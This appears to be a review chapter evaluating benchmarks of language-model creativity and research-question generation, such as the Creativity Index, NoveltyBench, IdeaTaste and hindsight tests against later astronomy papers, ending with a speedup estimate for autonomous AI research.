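The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's phrasing does not already appear in a large collection of web text. For a chosen phrase length L, the computer finds every phrase of at least L words in the text that also appears in the collection. The text's L-uniqueness is the share of its words that fall outside these phrases. The Creativity Index is the average L-uniqueness over a range of lengths, such as 5 to 11 words.

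Suppose the collection contains only this sentence: "Daily cleaning with disinfectant keeps resistance genes common on the ward." The table shows how the index would score that sentence and two others.

| Sentence | Idea | Index for lengths 5–7 | Index for lengths 5–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cleaning with disinfectant keeps resistance genes common on the ward. | Original | 0 | 0 |
| Because staff disinfect the ward every day, genes for resistance stay widespread there. | Same as the original | 1 | 1 |
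| Daily cleaning with disinfectant keeps resistance genes rare on the ward. | Opposite of the original | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The second sentence repeats the idea in other words and gets a perfect score. The third contradicts the original but scores lower because its first seven words match. For phrases of 5 to 7 words, only the last four of its 11 words fall outside the match, so its uniqueness is 4/11, or 0.36. For phrases of 8 to 11 words, nothing matches and its uniqueness is 1. The average over all seven lengths is 0.73. A real collection is much larger and would give different numbers, but the index would still compare phrases rather than ideas.

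The example also shows how much the range of lengths can matter. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, report that changing the range from 5–11 to 5–7 can change the difference between two sets of texts by a factor of two. They tested the Creativity Index and three other measures, including perplexity, on pairs of text sets, one labeled creative and the other uncreative. Perplexity is higher when the words of a text are harder for a language model to predict.

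| Texts compared (creative / uncreative) | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by people / by models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Unconventional / conventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Accepted / rejected research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index clearly separated only the two sets of stories. This result is ambiguous because Lu and colleagues labeled all the human stories creative and all the models' stories uncreative, so a tool that merely detected machine writing would have done equally well.

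The practical problems are a better test than the research papers. Lu and colleagues grouped the papers by their scores for soundness and presentation, but conference acceptance is still only a rough guide to originality. For the practical problems, they rephrased both kinds of solution in a consistent style, so that the sets differed in their ideas. The index scored the two sets almost the same, as we would expect if it mainly measures wording.

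Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative set in two of the three comparisons, and the scores overlapped heavily in all three. The fourth measure, which looks for common grammatical patterns, was also unreliable, since good ideas are often written in ordinary sentences, especially in research. It found these patterns in 97 percent of the models' stories and 77 percent of the human ones, but also in more of the unconventional solutions than the conventional ones.

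### How much the answers vary

The scores so far each rate a single answer, sometimes by comparing it with others, while output diversity describes the whole set of answers.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) runs each prompt ten times and counts the distinct answers. Two answers are distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. This criterion makes the benchmark much closer to a test of framing than a comparison of phrases.

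A second score also includes quality. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. For k answers, the formula is:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × sum of [pⁱ⁻¹ × quality of answer i, if it is new]

Here i is the answer's position in the sequence, and a repeated answer contributes nothing. Suppose three answers have quality scores of 8, 6 and 8, but the third repeats the first. The sum is 8 + 0.8 × 6 + 0 = 12.8. Multiplying this by the factor in front, 0.2 / 0.488 or about 0.41, gives a utility of about 5.2. If the third answer had been new, the utility would have been about 7.3.

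Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The tiny Llama 3.2-1B averaged 6.74, but its answers were poor, and its utility score of 2.81 was below GPT-4o's 3.27. The researchers also wrote eight answers themselves to each of 100 prompts, and these varied more than most models' answers.

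The counts depend on a small trained model that decides whether two answers are equivalent. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs. Errors can add up because the software compares each new answer with one example from every existing group. Suppose there are five groups, and the small model wrongly matches different answers 20 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, an answer that belongs in none of the groups has a 1 − 0.8⁵ chance, or about 67 percent, of being put in one anyway. The benchmark could therefore understate the variety of answers from the models whose answers vary most.

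#### The Hivemind measure

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured diversity with embeddings instead of groups. They sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For each set of 50, they calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. Subtracting this average from 1 gives a diversity score. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of the sets. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

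It is hard to tell from these numbers how often the models repeated an idea. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts, but they note that this is not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so they will have a higher similarity even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this effect using pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs were above 0.8.

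Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 therefore don't necessarily share an idea. But pairs of answers in Jiang and colleagues' data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after correcting for this. Neither group collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether people would repeat themselves less.

Labels give a clearer picture. Schaeffer and colleagues used the labels from their time metaphors to calculate an effective number of ideas:

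effective number = e^(−sum of p × ln p), where p is each idea's share

The effective number is 2 when two ideas are equally common, and it falls toward 1 as one becomes more common than the other. For the time metaphors, it was 6.2 when every metaphor in every answer was counted, but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that centered on one metaphor, 85 percent of which used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize how the Hivemind study measured repetition, but their own labels show a lot of repetition.

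An evaluator could use the same formula for research questions. Suppose a model proposes 40 questions about resistant bacteria, of which 30 are about disinfectant, five about staffing and five about plumbing. The effective number is about 2.1, no matter how the model words the disinfectant questions. As with rarity, this only works if the labels correctly group questions by framing.

A model with a low diversity score may still be able to produce other ideas, because each run starts without access to the answers from the others. Zhang and colleagues found that variety could increase when they gave the model its earlier answers and required a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured diversity by changing only the prompt.

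### Do word tests predict creative work?

Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on four word tests with their results on seven benchmarks of creative work. Three of the tests are the Divergent Association Task, its conditional version and a 30-item Remote Associates Test. The fourth, PACE, asks for chains of 20 words in which each word is associated with the one before it. A chain scores well if each word is far in meaning, on average, from all the earlier ones, so a chain that goes from "rock" to "beach" to "clock" scores higher than one whose words all relate to stones.

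The study covered 55 models from ten developers. The benchmarks fall into four groups:

- **Creative writing.** In Arena, users vote between two models' answers. In EQ-Bench, a Claude model compares them. The Mazur benchmark is the story test with mandatory elements.
- **Output diversity.** These are NoveltyBench's utility score and the Hivemind diversity score.
- **Combining ideas.** Kombine asks models to find links between unrelated things and build new concepts from them.
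- **Scientific ideation.** The only benchmark here is LiveIdeaBench.

To control for general ability, Schapiro and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They predicted each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtracted the prediction, and checked whether word test scores correlated with the remainder. In the table, the first figure is the plain correlation and the second is the correlation after this control. An asterisk means p < 0.05.

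| Benchmark | Models | Divergent Association Task | Conditional version | PACE | Remote Associates Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena writing | 54 | 0.49* → 0.39* | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.71* → 0.41* | 0.62* → 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 35 | 0.76* → 0.53* | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.71* → 0.30 | 0.44* → 0.08 |
| Mazur stories | 21 | 0.61* → 0.68* | 0.29 → 0.39 | 0.76* → 0.52* | 0.51* → 0.28 |
| Hivemind diversity | 25 | 0.30 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.31 | −0.05 → 0.07 | −0.24 → −0.12 |
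| NoveltyBench utility | 27 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.17 | −0.02 → −0.01 |
| Kombine | 20 | 0.69* → 0.32 | −0.06 → −0.26 | 0.70* → 0.22 | 0.58* → 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 28 | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.05 → −0.04 | 0.44* → 0.28 | 0.23 → 0.07 |

The model counts are for the plain correlations. Some models had no MMLU-Pro score, so the controlled figures often rest on fewer.

#### Creative writing

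The Divergent Association Task was the only test that predicted all three writing benchmarks after the control. The Remote Associates Test predicted none of them after the control, so its correlations without the control probably reflect general ability.

Schapiro and colleagues also worked out how high a controlled correlation can be. If v is the plain correlation between test and benchmark, and R is the correlation between the benchmark and general ability, then:

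highest possible controlled correlation = v × √(1 − R²) + |R| × √(1 − v²)

For Arena, R is 0.87. General ability already explains so much of the benchmark that even a test that predicted Arena scores perfectly (v = 1) could reach only 0.49 after the control. The Remote Associates Test, with v = 0.62, could have reached about 0.99 but reached 0.15, so the ceiling doesn't explain its poor result.

The result for the Divergent Association Task is less secure than it looks in the table, where the figures average three embeddings. With the test's original embedding alone, the controlled correlations for Arena and EQ-Bench were 0.29 and 0.31, and neither was significant. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of general ability, so controlling for it may not remove all of that ability's effect on the results.

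The conditional version was meant to be an improvement, but it predicted nothing, probably because it ignores differences in relevance to the cue above a minimum level. Schapiro and colleagues found that relevance alone predicted good writing better than the distance between words did. Relevance correlated with Arena scores at 0.50, compared with −0.12 for distance.

None of this is strong evidence about framing, because a word test that predicts these scores could be predicting style, vocabulary or skill in carrying out a given premise.

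#### Scientific ideation and statistical power

For scientific ideation, only PACE had a significant plain correlation, and it was no longer significant after the control. But the controlled analysis included only 20 to 22 models, and according to Schapiro and colleagues, a sample of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more. The study would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.3, so it can't rule out that word tests have some value in predicting research ideas. Schapiro and colleagues point out that the same tests showed large correlations with writing in samples of similar size, which suggests that any link with scientific ideation is weaker.

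The samples for output diversity were about as small. For the Divergent Association Task and Hivemind diversity, the plain correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.62. The correlation is therefore not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two measures are unrelated.

### One unusual answer or many different ones

The models' word lists are stronger evidence that giving unusual answers is different from giving varied ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models on the Divergent Association Task. At a temperature of 1, it included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Its 40 lists contained 400 words, but only 98 different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, put "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Command R+, which ranked 14th, used 351 different words and never repeated one more than seven times.

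The formula compares words only within a list, so it can't detect repetition across lists. Forty copies of one excellent list get the same average score as forty different lists that are equally good. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish point creativity, the ability to give one unusual answer, from distributional creativity, the ability to keep giving different ones.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may raise its score while making its answers less varied. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this tuning. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B went from 341 different words to 13, so it was giving almost the same list every time. The sample is small, and one model's score fell after tuning, but the number of different words fell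 in all five.

The difference matters when evaluators test framing. An evaluator who counts successes over forty runs may be counting the same idea forty times, such as one good question about resistant bacteria. A researcher who needs only one such question may not care that the model would give it to everyone else too.

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), is designed to reward both qualities in one score. Models must list as many chains of facts as they can between two real things, such as an actor and a particular kind of film. A chain adds more to the score if its links are true and specific, and if it differs from the chains already counted. Across 105 queries, the score correlated at 0.55 with the average creativity rating of two of the researchers, so it partly captures what they meant by creativity.

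GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Claude Opus 4.7 did poorly, mainly because it stopped early. Even at its highest effort setting, it gave about six correct chains per query, compared with about 23 for GPT-5.5. A low score can therefore reflect a short response rather than an inability to generate more ideas.

Good chains from different models also tended to be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance from a good chain to its nearest neighbor was only 0.02 to 0.06. With so many chains to compare, some near matches are inevitable, and Wadhwa and colleagues had no human chains to show how much overlap is normal. CREATE measures distance with embeddings, so rewording a chain could still make it look slightly more original.

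## Comparing a model's questions with those researchers pursue

Published research lets evaluators assess a model's questions without relying on ratings of originality, because it shows which questions thousands of people thought worth months of work. Evaluators can compare the range of framings in the model's questions with the range in published papers, to see whether models notice the same kinds of gaps in a literature as people do. They can also give a model only the papers published before a certain date, have it propose questions, and check which ones later papers take up. Both methods assume that what researchers did is a guide to what was worth doing, which is only partly true.

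### What kinds of gaps models notice

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine language models. About half the papers came from machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which mainly covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and picked out four to eight earlier papers that seemed to have led to it. Each of the nine models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea.

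Chen and colleagues split every idea into a motivation (why the study is needed) and a method, and GPT-5.4-mini assigned each part to one of seven categories. The motivation categories describe the kind of gap rather than the subject, so three people who study drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals could each have a different motivation. One may be puzzled that the bacteria persist after doctors stop prescribing the drug (a contradiction). Another may notice that nobody measures resistance in sink drains (an evidence gap). A third may want to connect research on disinfectants with research on resistance genes (a bridge).

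Bridges made up 12.1 percent of the human motivations and 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the models'. Combining or unifying existing work was also the main method less often in human ideas (5.1 percent) than in model ideas (22.5 to 38.7 percent). In one-sentence summaries of the ideas, "integrate" was the main verb for 34 percent of the ideas from two of the models and 2 percent of the human ideas. People more often proposed replacing part of an existing method (9 percent, against 1 percent for the two models).

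Chen and colleagues measure the overall difference with total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over all categories of |human share − model share|

The distance is the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human proportions. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the two sources share no category. The table reduces the seven motivation categories to two and uses the lowest model figure.

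| | Bridge | Any other motivation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.121 | 0.879 |
| Model | 0.471 | 0.529 |
| Difference | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The distance is ½ × (0.350 + 0.350), or 0.35. Merging categories can't increase the distance, so the distance over all seven must be at least this large. The published distances run from 0.348, which agrees apart from rounding, to 0.521. The highest equals the excess of bridges in the model that used them most (0.642 − 0.121), so that model didn't overuse any other category. The gap in motivations is therefore mostly due to overuse of bridges. The gap in methods was smaller for every model, with distances from 0.211 to 0.391.

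### A task that only the models did

The researchers behind the published papers chose what to read and had their own expertise, failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, whereas the models received six abstracts and a request for an idea. The models' reading lists were reconstructed from the finished papers by asking which earlier works had shaped each one. Such a list contains the works an idea drew on, but not whatever led someone to combine them. Connecting the papers is an obvious response, and a researcher who received the same abstracts might well do the same.

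The human ideas also benefit from hindsight, as the researchers' questions in RQ-Bench did. A project that began as an attempt to combine two techniques may end up as a paper about why one of them fails, and the extraction would record only the later motivation. Abandoned projects don't appear. Proposals that people wrote before doing any work, such as those in the first study by Si and colleagues, would be a fairer comparison.

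The instructions could also have encouraged bridges, because they described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and asked for a motivation that synthesizes the research gap. Chen and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral verbs and reran two of the models. The share of bridges fell from 49.7 to 44.9 percent for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2 to 54.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording was not the main cause. In a test on 1,000 papers, giving the same two models summaries of the full texts instead of abstracts made bridges more common. In both checks, the model still got a few papers and had to base its idea on them alone, so neither check tests whether this setup produces the bridges.

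The labels are a smaller concern. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5.4-mini's labels for 150 ideas and agreed with them closely (a kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods). But they saw each label before deciding whether it was acceptable, which tends to raise agreement.

The study is good evidence that models tend to connect whatever papers they receive, which matters because many idea-generation systems begin by searching the literature. More reasoning seems to strengthen this tendency. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, its share of bridges rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent. The study can't show what a model would notice in a set of ward records.

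*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar narrowness in 219,655 ideas from five models across 12 scientific fields. Each idea started from five papers, though most of the systems could search for more. The ideas covered 28.5 percent of the following year's most common keywords in their field, while human papers that cited the same starting papers covered 36.5 percent. The comparison has the same imbalance, because a human paper had to cite only one of the five papers and could otherwise be about anything. Of the models' ideas, 10.5 percent addressed a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method. This suggests that the models mostly kept the questions they were given, but we would need the same figures for the human papers to know whether 10.5 percent is low.

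### Checking proposals against the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models search the literature in four areas of AI research, as it stood at the end of 2025, and write proposals in batches of 300. The models worked under four conditions. In the most open one, a model received only the definition of its area. In the other three, it also received an assigned topic, a list of the area's common tasks and methods, or an assigned topic together with access to earlier proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers released between January and August 2026.

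The matching score works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.
2. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals in a batch.
3. GPT-5.6 Luna compares the summaries heading by heading. A heading counts as matched if at least one of the five proposals agrees with the paper on it.
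4. The score is the average share of headings matched, with more weight on headings that rarely match.

The weight depends on how often the 2026 papers match each other:

weight = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on this heading)

In machine learning systems, for example, 28.3 percent of the papers matched another paper's problem, which gives problems a weight of 1.8. Only 4.0 percent matched another paper's approach, which gives approaches a weight of 4.6. Approaches and plans together make up nearly three-quarters of the total weight in this area, so the overall score depends more on the proposed approach and plan than on the choice of problem.

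The 2026 papers scored 10.5 to 13.9 percent against each other, depending on the area. The models' proposals averaged 18 percent of that human level, and no batch reached half of it. The models did slightly better at citing the same earlier work, reaching 26 percent of the human level.

The human level isn't what a person would score on the same task, because researchers writing in 2026 could read other work from that year, and one group may have released several related papers. Each area also had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, compared with 300 proposals in a batch, so the papers had more chances to match. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers. The models' scores rose slowly and stayed far below the human level, so batch size explains only a small part of the gap.

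### Do models differ in problems or in approaches?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models come closer to people in the problems they choose than in their concrete approaches. This seems to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found a larger gap in motivations than in methods. The table shows how many of the 2026 papers had a match under each heading, averaged over the four areas and, for the models, the four conditions.

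| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Both models matched problems far more often than approaches, but so did the human papers. An approach is more specific than a problem, so two approaches can differ in more ways. Llama 4 Scout reached 26 percent of the human level for problems and 31 percent for approaches, so it had no particular weakness in approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 8 percent for problems and 5 percent for approaches, a much smaller difference than in the raw figures. Part of the conflict therefore comes from the matching rule.

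The coarse categories used by Chen and colleagues probably account for another part, because they can hide large differences between methods. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2026 paper about models made of many specialized parts, called experts, only a few of which fit in memory at once. Loading the others is slow, so the paper's method retrains the component that chooses experts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal would do nearly the same thing. Another would leave the model unchanged, predict which experts a request will need, and load them early. IdeaTaste counts only the first proposal as a match on approach, but the paper and both proposals could fall into the broad category of optimization.

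The measures also capture different things. Suppose people write 100 papers on 50 problems, two on each. A model writes 100 proposals, 51 on one of those problems and one on each of the other 49. The model covers every problem that people studied, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.49 because 51 percent of its proposals concern one problem, compared with 2 percent of the papers.

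The same contrast appears within IdeaTaste. Zhong and colleagues labeled the tasks and methods in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research. When the model was given only the research area, the distance between its proposals and human work was 0.72 for tasks and 0.66 for methods. The distance was also larger for tasks in the other three conditions, though negligibly so in one. These proposals therefore differed from human work more in their tasks when compared by proportions, as Chen and colleagues' results would suggest, but more in their approaches when compared by matches. This is only one model in one area, but it shows that both findings can be true of the same proposals.

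The labels also cast some doubt on the conclusion that choosing a direction is the easier part. In the most open condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals used 36 different task labels, while the human papers used 200. The tasks it missed made up half of the human total. This share fell to 23 percent when the experimenters assigned topics, so part of the model's success in covering the community's directions came from the instructions.

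### What became of a model's questions

A matching score can't show whether later work answered a question. Mao checked for answers using questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. The main test cut off the literature at the end of 2020 and compared the questions with 5,754 later papers. GPT-4.1 judged whether the most similar later papers had taken up each question, whether they had answered it, and whether they had refuted its premise. A refuted premise counts as a success because the question pointed to something the field had wrong.

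Six generators produced the questions. In one, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions. In two others, a simple program without a language model searched for pairs of abstracts with conflicting claims about the same object, such as one reporting a molecule that the other failed to find. Either GPT-4.1 or a fixed template then turned each conflict into a question. The remaining three drew on highly cited papers, review articles and randomly chosen papers.

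| Source of the questions | Taken up | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Disagreements, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Disagreements, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Highly cited papers, fixed template | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Open questions in review articles | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| Random papers, fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

The review articles supplied 49 questions, and each of the other sources supplied 125. Human raters agreed only weakly about these labels, so the differences between sources are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. When two other models judged a smaller sample, the most important difference, between GPT-4.1 working alone and GPT-4.1 wording the disagreements, was in the same direction for answered questions.

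Later papers took up nearly all the questions that GPT-4.1 wrote alone, but they didn't answer them significantly more often than questions based on random papers. Only 5 percent of GPT-4.1's own questions named a specific object, compared with at least 95 percent of those based on disagreements. This difference makes the share of questions answered hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Astronomers can more easily settle whether one planet has ammonia than what shapes the clouds on hot planets, but the broader question may be more worth asking.

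GPT-4.1 did best when the program had already found the problem, which shows it was good at turning a disagreement into a clear question. That is closer to execution than to framing. Mao concludes that most of the foresight came from disagreements in the literature rather than from the language model. But questions about the same kind of disagreement did much worse when they were written from a fixed template, so the wording also mattered. Prompting GPT-4.1 once with a sample of abstracts is also a weak test of what newer models could do.

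Jiang (2026) ran a similar test on AI research in *HINDSIGHT*. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 research ideas, and a program searched for similar papers from the 30 months after June 2023. It found a match for 81 percent of the ideas the model wrote after reading earlier papers, and for 42 percent of those it wrote from only a topic name. Each idea's score also reflected the citations and publication venues of the matching papers. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those that a model judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang interprets this as a sign that the judge overvalues ideas that merely sound novel. However, a truly original idea would also be less likely to match a paper from those 30 months.

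### Could the models have read the answers?

A test on past literature is of little use if the model was trained on the papers that came next. Blocking its access to later papers during the test doesn't remove what it learned in training. Jiang used a model whose training data run to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang calls this a safety margin, but it means the training data may include some of the papers that count as successful predictions.

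The simplest remedy is to use a model whose training text ends before the cutoff. IdeaTaste includes two, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose developers report data cutoffs of August 2024 and February 2025. They averaged 26 percent of the human level on idea matching, compared with 14 percent for the four newer models that might have seen some of the 2026 papers. If exposure had helped a lot, we would expect the newer models to score higher. But the models differ in many other ways, and the older ones may write vaguer proposals that match more easily.

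Zhong and colleagues also compared how well a single model matched papers from before and after its training cutoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data end in March 2026, so they could include papers from the first three months of the year but not later ones. After adjustment for the human level in each period, the model's questions matched the earlier papers better in nine of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. For that model at least, exposure to the papers doesn't seem to have made much difference.

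A model trained only on text from before, say, 1990 would allow a much longer test period, because evaluators could check its questions against decades of later work. But it would have far less text to learn from, so a poor result might not apply to current models.

Mao instead used GPT-4.1 throughout and varied the cutoff. The model's training data end in June 2024, so they can't include the papers that followed the last cutoff, from January 2025 to June 2026. The table shows the share of questions answered, with about 50 questions in each cell.

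| Source of the questions | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Disagreements, worded by GPT-4.1 | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| Disagreements, fixed template | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Random papers, fixed template | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

Neither set of questions worded by GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse after the model's training data ended, even though researchers had only 18 months to answer them instead of four years. Memory of later papers therefore doesn't seem to explain the results, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate effect. The table also weakens the case for the program that finds disagreements, because its questions, when worded with a fixed template, did worse than GPT-4.1's own at three of the four cutoffs.

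People who edit a test's questions can also leak later findings into them. One question in a ten-question pilot by Mao originally took for granted the very low water level reported for the planet HD 209458 b. Before the test, people who already knew the later literature rephrased it to ask whether the low level was real or an artifact of the analysis. Three later studies found roughly as much water as the sun's composition would predict, which made this the pilot's only refuted premise. Mao published a log of such edits, but readers can't tell from it whether the editors would have made the same change without that knowledge.

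### Popular questions and neglected ones

Even when nothing has leaked, a question on a popular topic will probably receive attention whatever its merits, as the random questions did in 73 percent of cases. Evaluators can allow for this by including random questions as a baseline. They can also count refuted premises, which are harder to find just by choosing popular topics. But counting them doesn't completely remove the bias toward popular topics, because famous results receive more scrutiny, which overturns some of them.

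Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement with a research community, not scientific merit. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from the study's expert reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores and the highest rating of the six models, though the reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each. People wrote some of the 2026 papers with help from models, and if researchers begin to take more of their ideas from models, matching scores could rise even if the models don't improve.

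Neglected questions create the opposite problem, because a good question can go unanswered for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mao's pilot included the question of whether the James Webb Space Telescope had confirmed earlier predictions about detecting carbon dioxide on the TRAPPIST-1 planets. If the telescope's launch had been delayed by five years, the test would have recorded this question as ignored.

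Zhong and colleagues investigated whether their unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities of this kind. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which, and each document received two reviews. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. The table shows the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

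| | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched papers | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Unmatched papers | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Matched proposals | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Unmatched proposals | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The overall ratings hardly support this, since they differ by only 1.3 points between matched and unmatched proposals. The unmatched proposals did score lower for feasibility and expected success, but with 48 proposals in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

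The larger gap between papers and proposals has other possible explanations. Reviewers labeled the proposals as AI-generated in 86 percent of reviews and the papers in 39 percent, so a dislike of machine writing could have affected the ratings. Reviewers also read the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract often reports that the method worked, which would raise its rating for expected success.

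Averages are also a poor way to look for neglected opportunities. If two of the 48 unmatched proposals were excellent and the rest were dull, the average would be low, but a researcher would still want to find those two. A better test would be to have researchers carry out a sample of unmatched proposals, as they did with assigned ideas in the study by Si and colleagues.

Evaluators can avoid contamination altogether by freezing a model's questions now and comparing them with papers published later. On August 17, 2026, Mao froze 200 astronomy questions, 50 from each of four generators, for comparison with papers published from 2027 to 2030. The scoring can't begin until 2031, when the generators will be long out of date. Zhong and colleagues plan to update their benchmark continuously with proposals from newer models, which would give quicker results. Neither plan solves the problems of popularity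 and neglect. Mao's questions are also public, so astronomers could take some of them up after reading them, which would inflate the generators' scores. Keeping a random half of the questions private until the scoring would show how large this effect is.

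## Forecasting autonomous research ability from these results

Nobody can score Mao's frozen astronomy questions until 2031, but people who forecast AI progress already want to know when models will do research on their own. For now, they have to work from evidence about separate parts of research.

### Five parts of a research project

A model would have to do all five things in this table to conduct research autonomously. The middle column shows what each would mean in the study of resistant bacteria.

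| Part | Example | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Asking why the bacteria persist after doctors stop prescribing the drug | Ratings of questions, and comparisons with later papers |
| Choosing an approach | Suspecting the disinfectant | Projects that researchers carried out from assigned ideas, and solutions to open problems |
| Running the work | Swabbing the drains and sequencing the samples | Coding benchmarks, and companies' records of what their models do |
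| Reading the results | Deciding whether a decline in the resistance gene is real | TasteVal, which measures this together with experiment design |
| Selecting what to continue | Dropping the hypothesis, or extending the study to other hospitals | TasteVal within a single project, and tests of how well models rank proposals |

The evidence is weakest for choosing problems. Nobody seems to have had research teams work on both model-chosen and human-chosen problems and compared the results. Companies also seem slow to let models make this choice. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites an early 2026 assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The assessment found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on models to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

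### What one slow part does to the whole

An unmeasured part can matter far more than its share of the time suggests. Suppose that choosing problems takes 10 percent of a project and stays at human speed, while everything else becomes 20 times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / (0.10 + 0.90 / 20) = 1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9

If choosing the problem takes 10 percent of a project's time and doesn't get faster, the whole project can be at most 10 times faster, even if the other parts take no time. Making the other parts 40 times faster instead of 20 raises the overall speedup from 6.9 to 8.2. Leaving them at 20 and making problem choice twice as fast raises it to 10.5. These results depend heavily on the assumed 10 percent. If problem choice took 30 percent of the time, making the other parts 20 times faster would make the whole project only 3 times faster.

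The calculation fails if models don't need new problems. OpenAI's October manuscripts drew on about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had already formulated, and a company that wants cheaper training can pursue that goal for years. Having humans choose the problems doesn't slow research until such a backlog runs out.

The limit on overall speedup can also fail to hold if models can try many problems quickly. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, and the researcher spends five of them choosing a good problem. The researcher could instead choose in half a week, but only one in three of these quick choices is good, so finding a good one takes three attempts on average. If the other work is 20 times faster, each quick attempt takes 0.5 + 2.25 weeks, and three take 8.25 weeks. The careful project takes 7.25 weeks, so it is still faster. But if the other work is 100 times faster, three quick attempts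 take 2.85 weeks and the careful project takes 5.45. The overall speedup is then about 17.5, above the limit of 10 that five weeks of choosing would seem to impose. This only works if somebody can quickly tell which of the three projects was worthwhile, so it moves some of the work from choosing problems to reading results.

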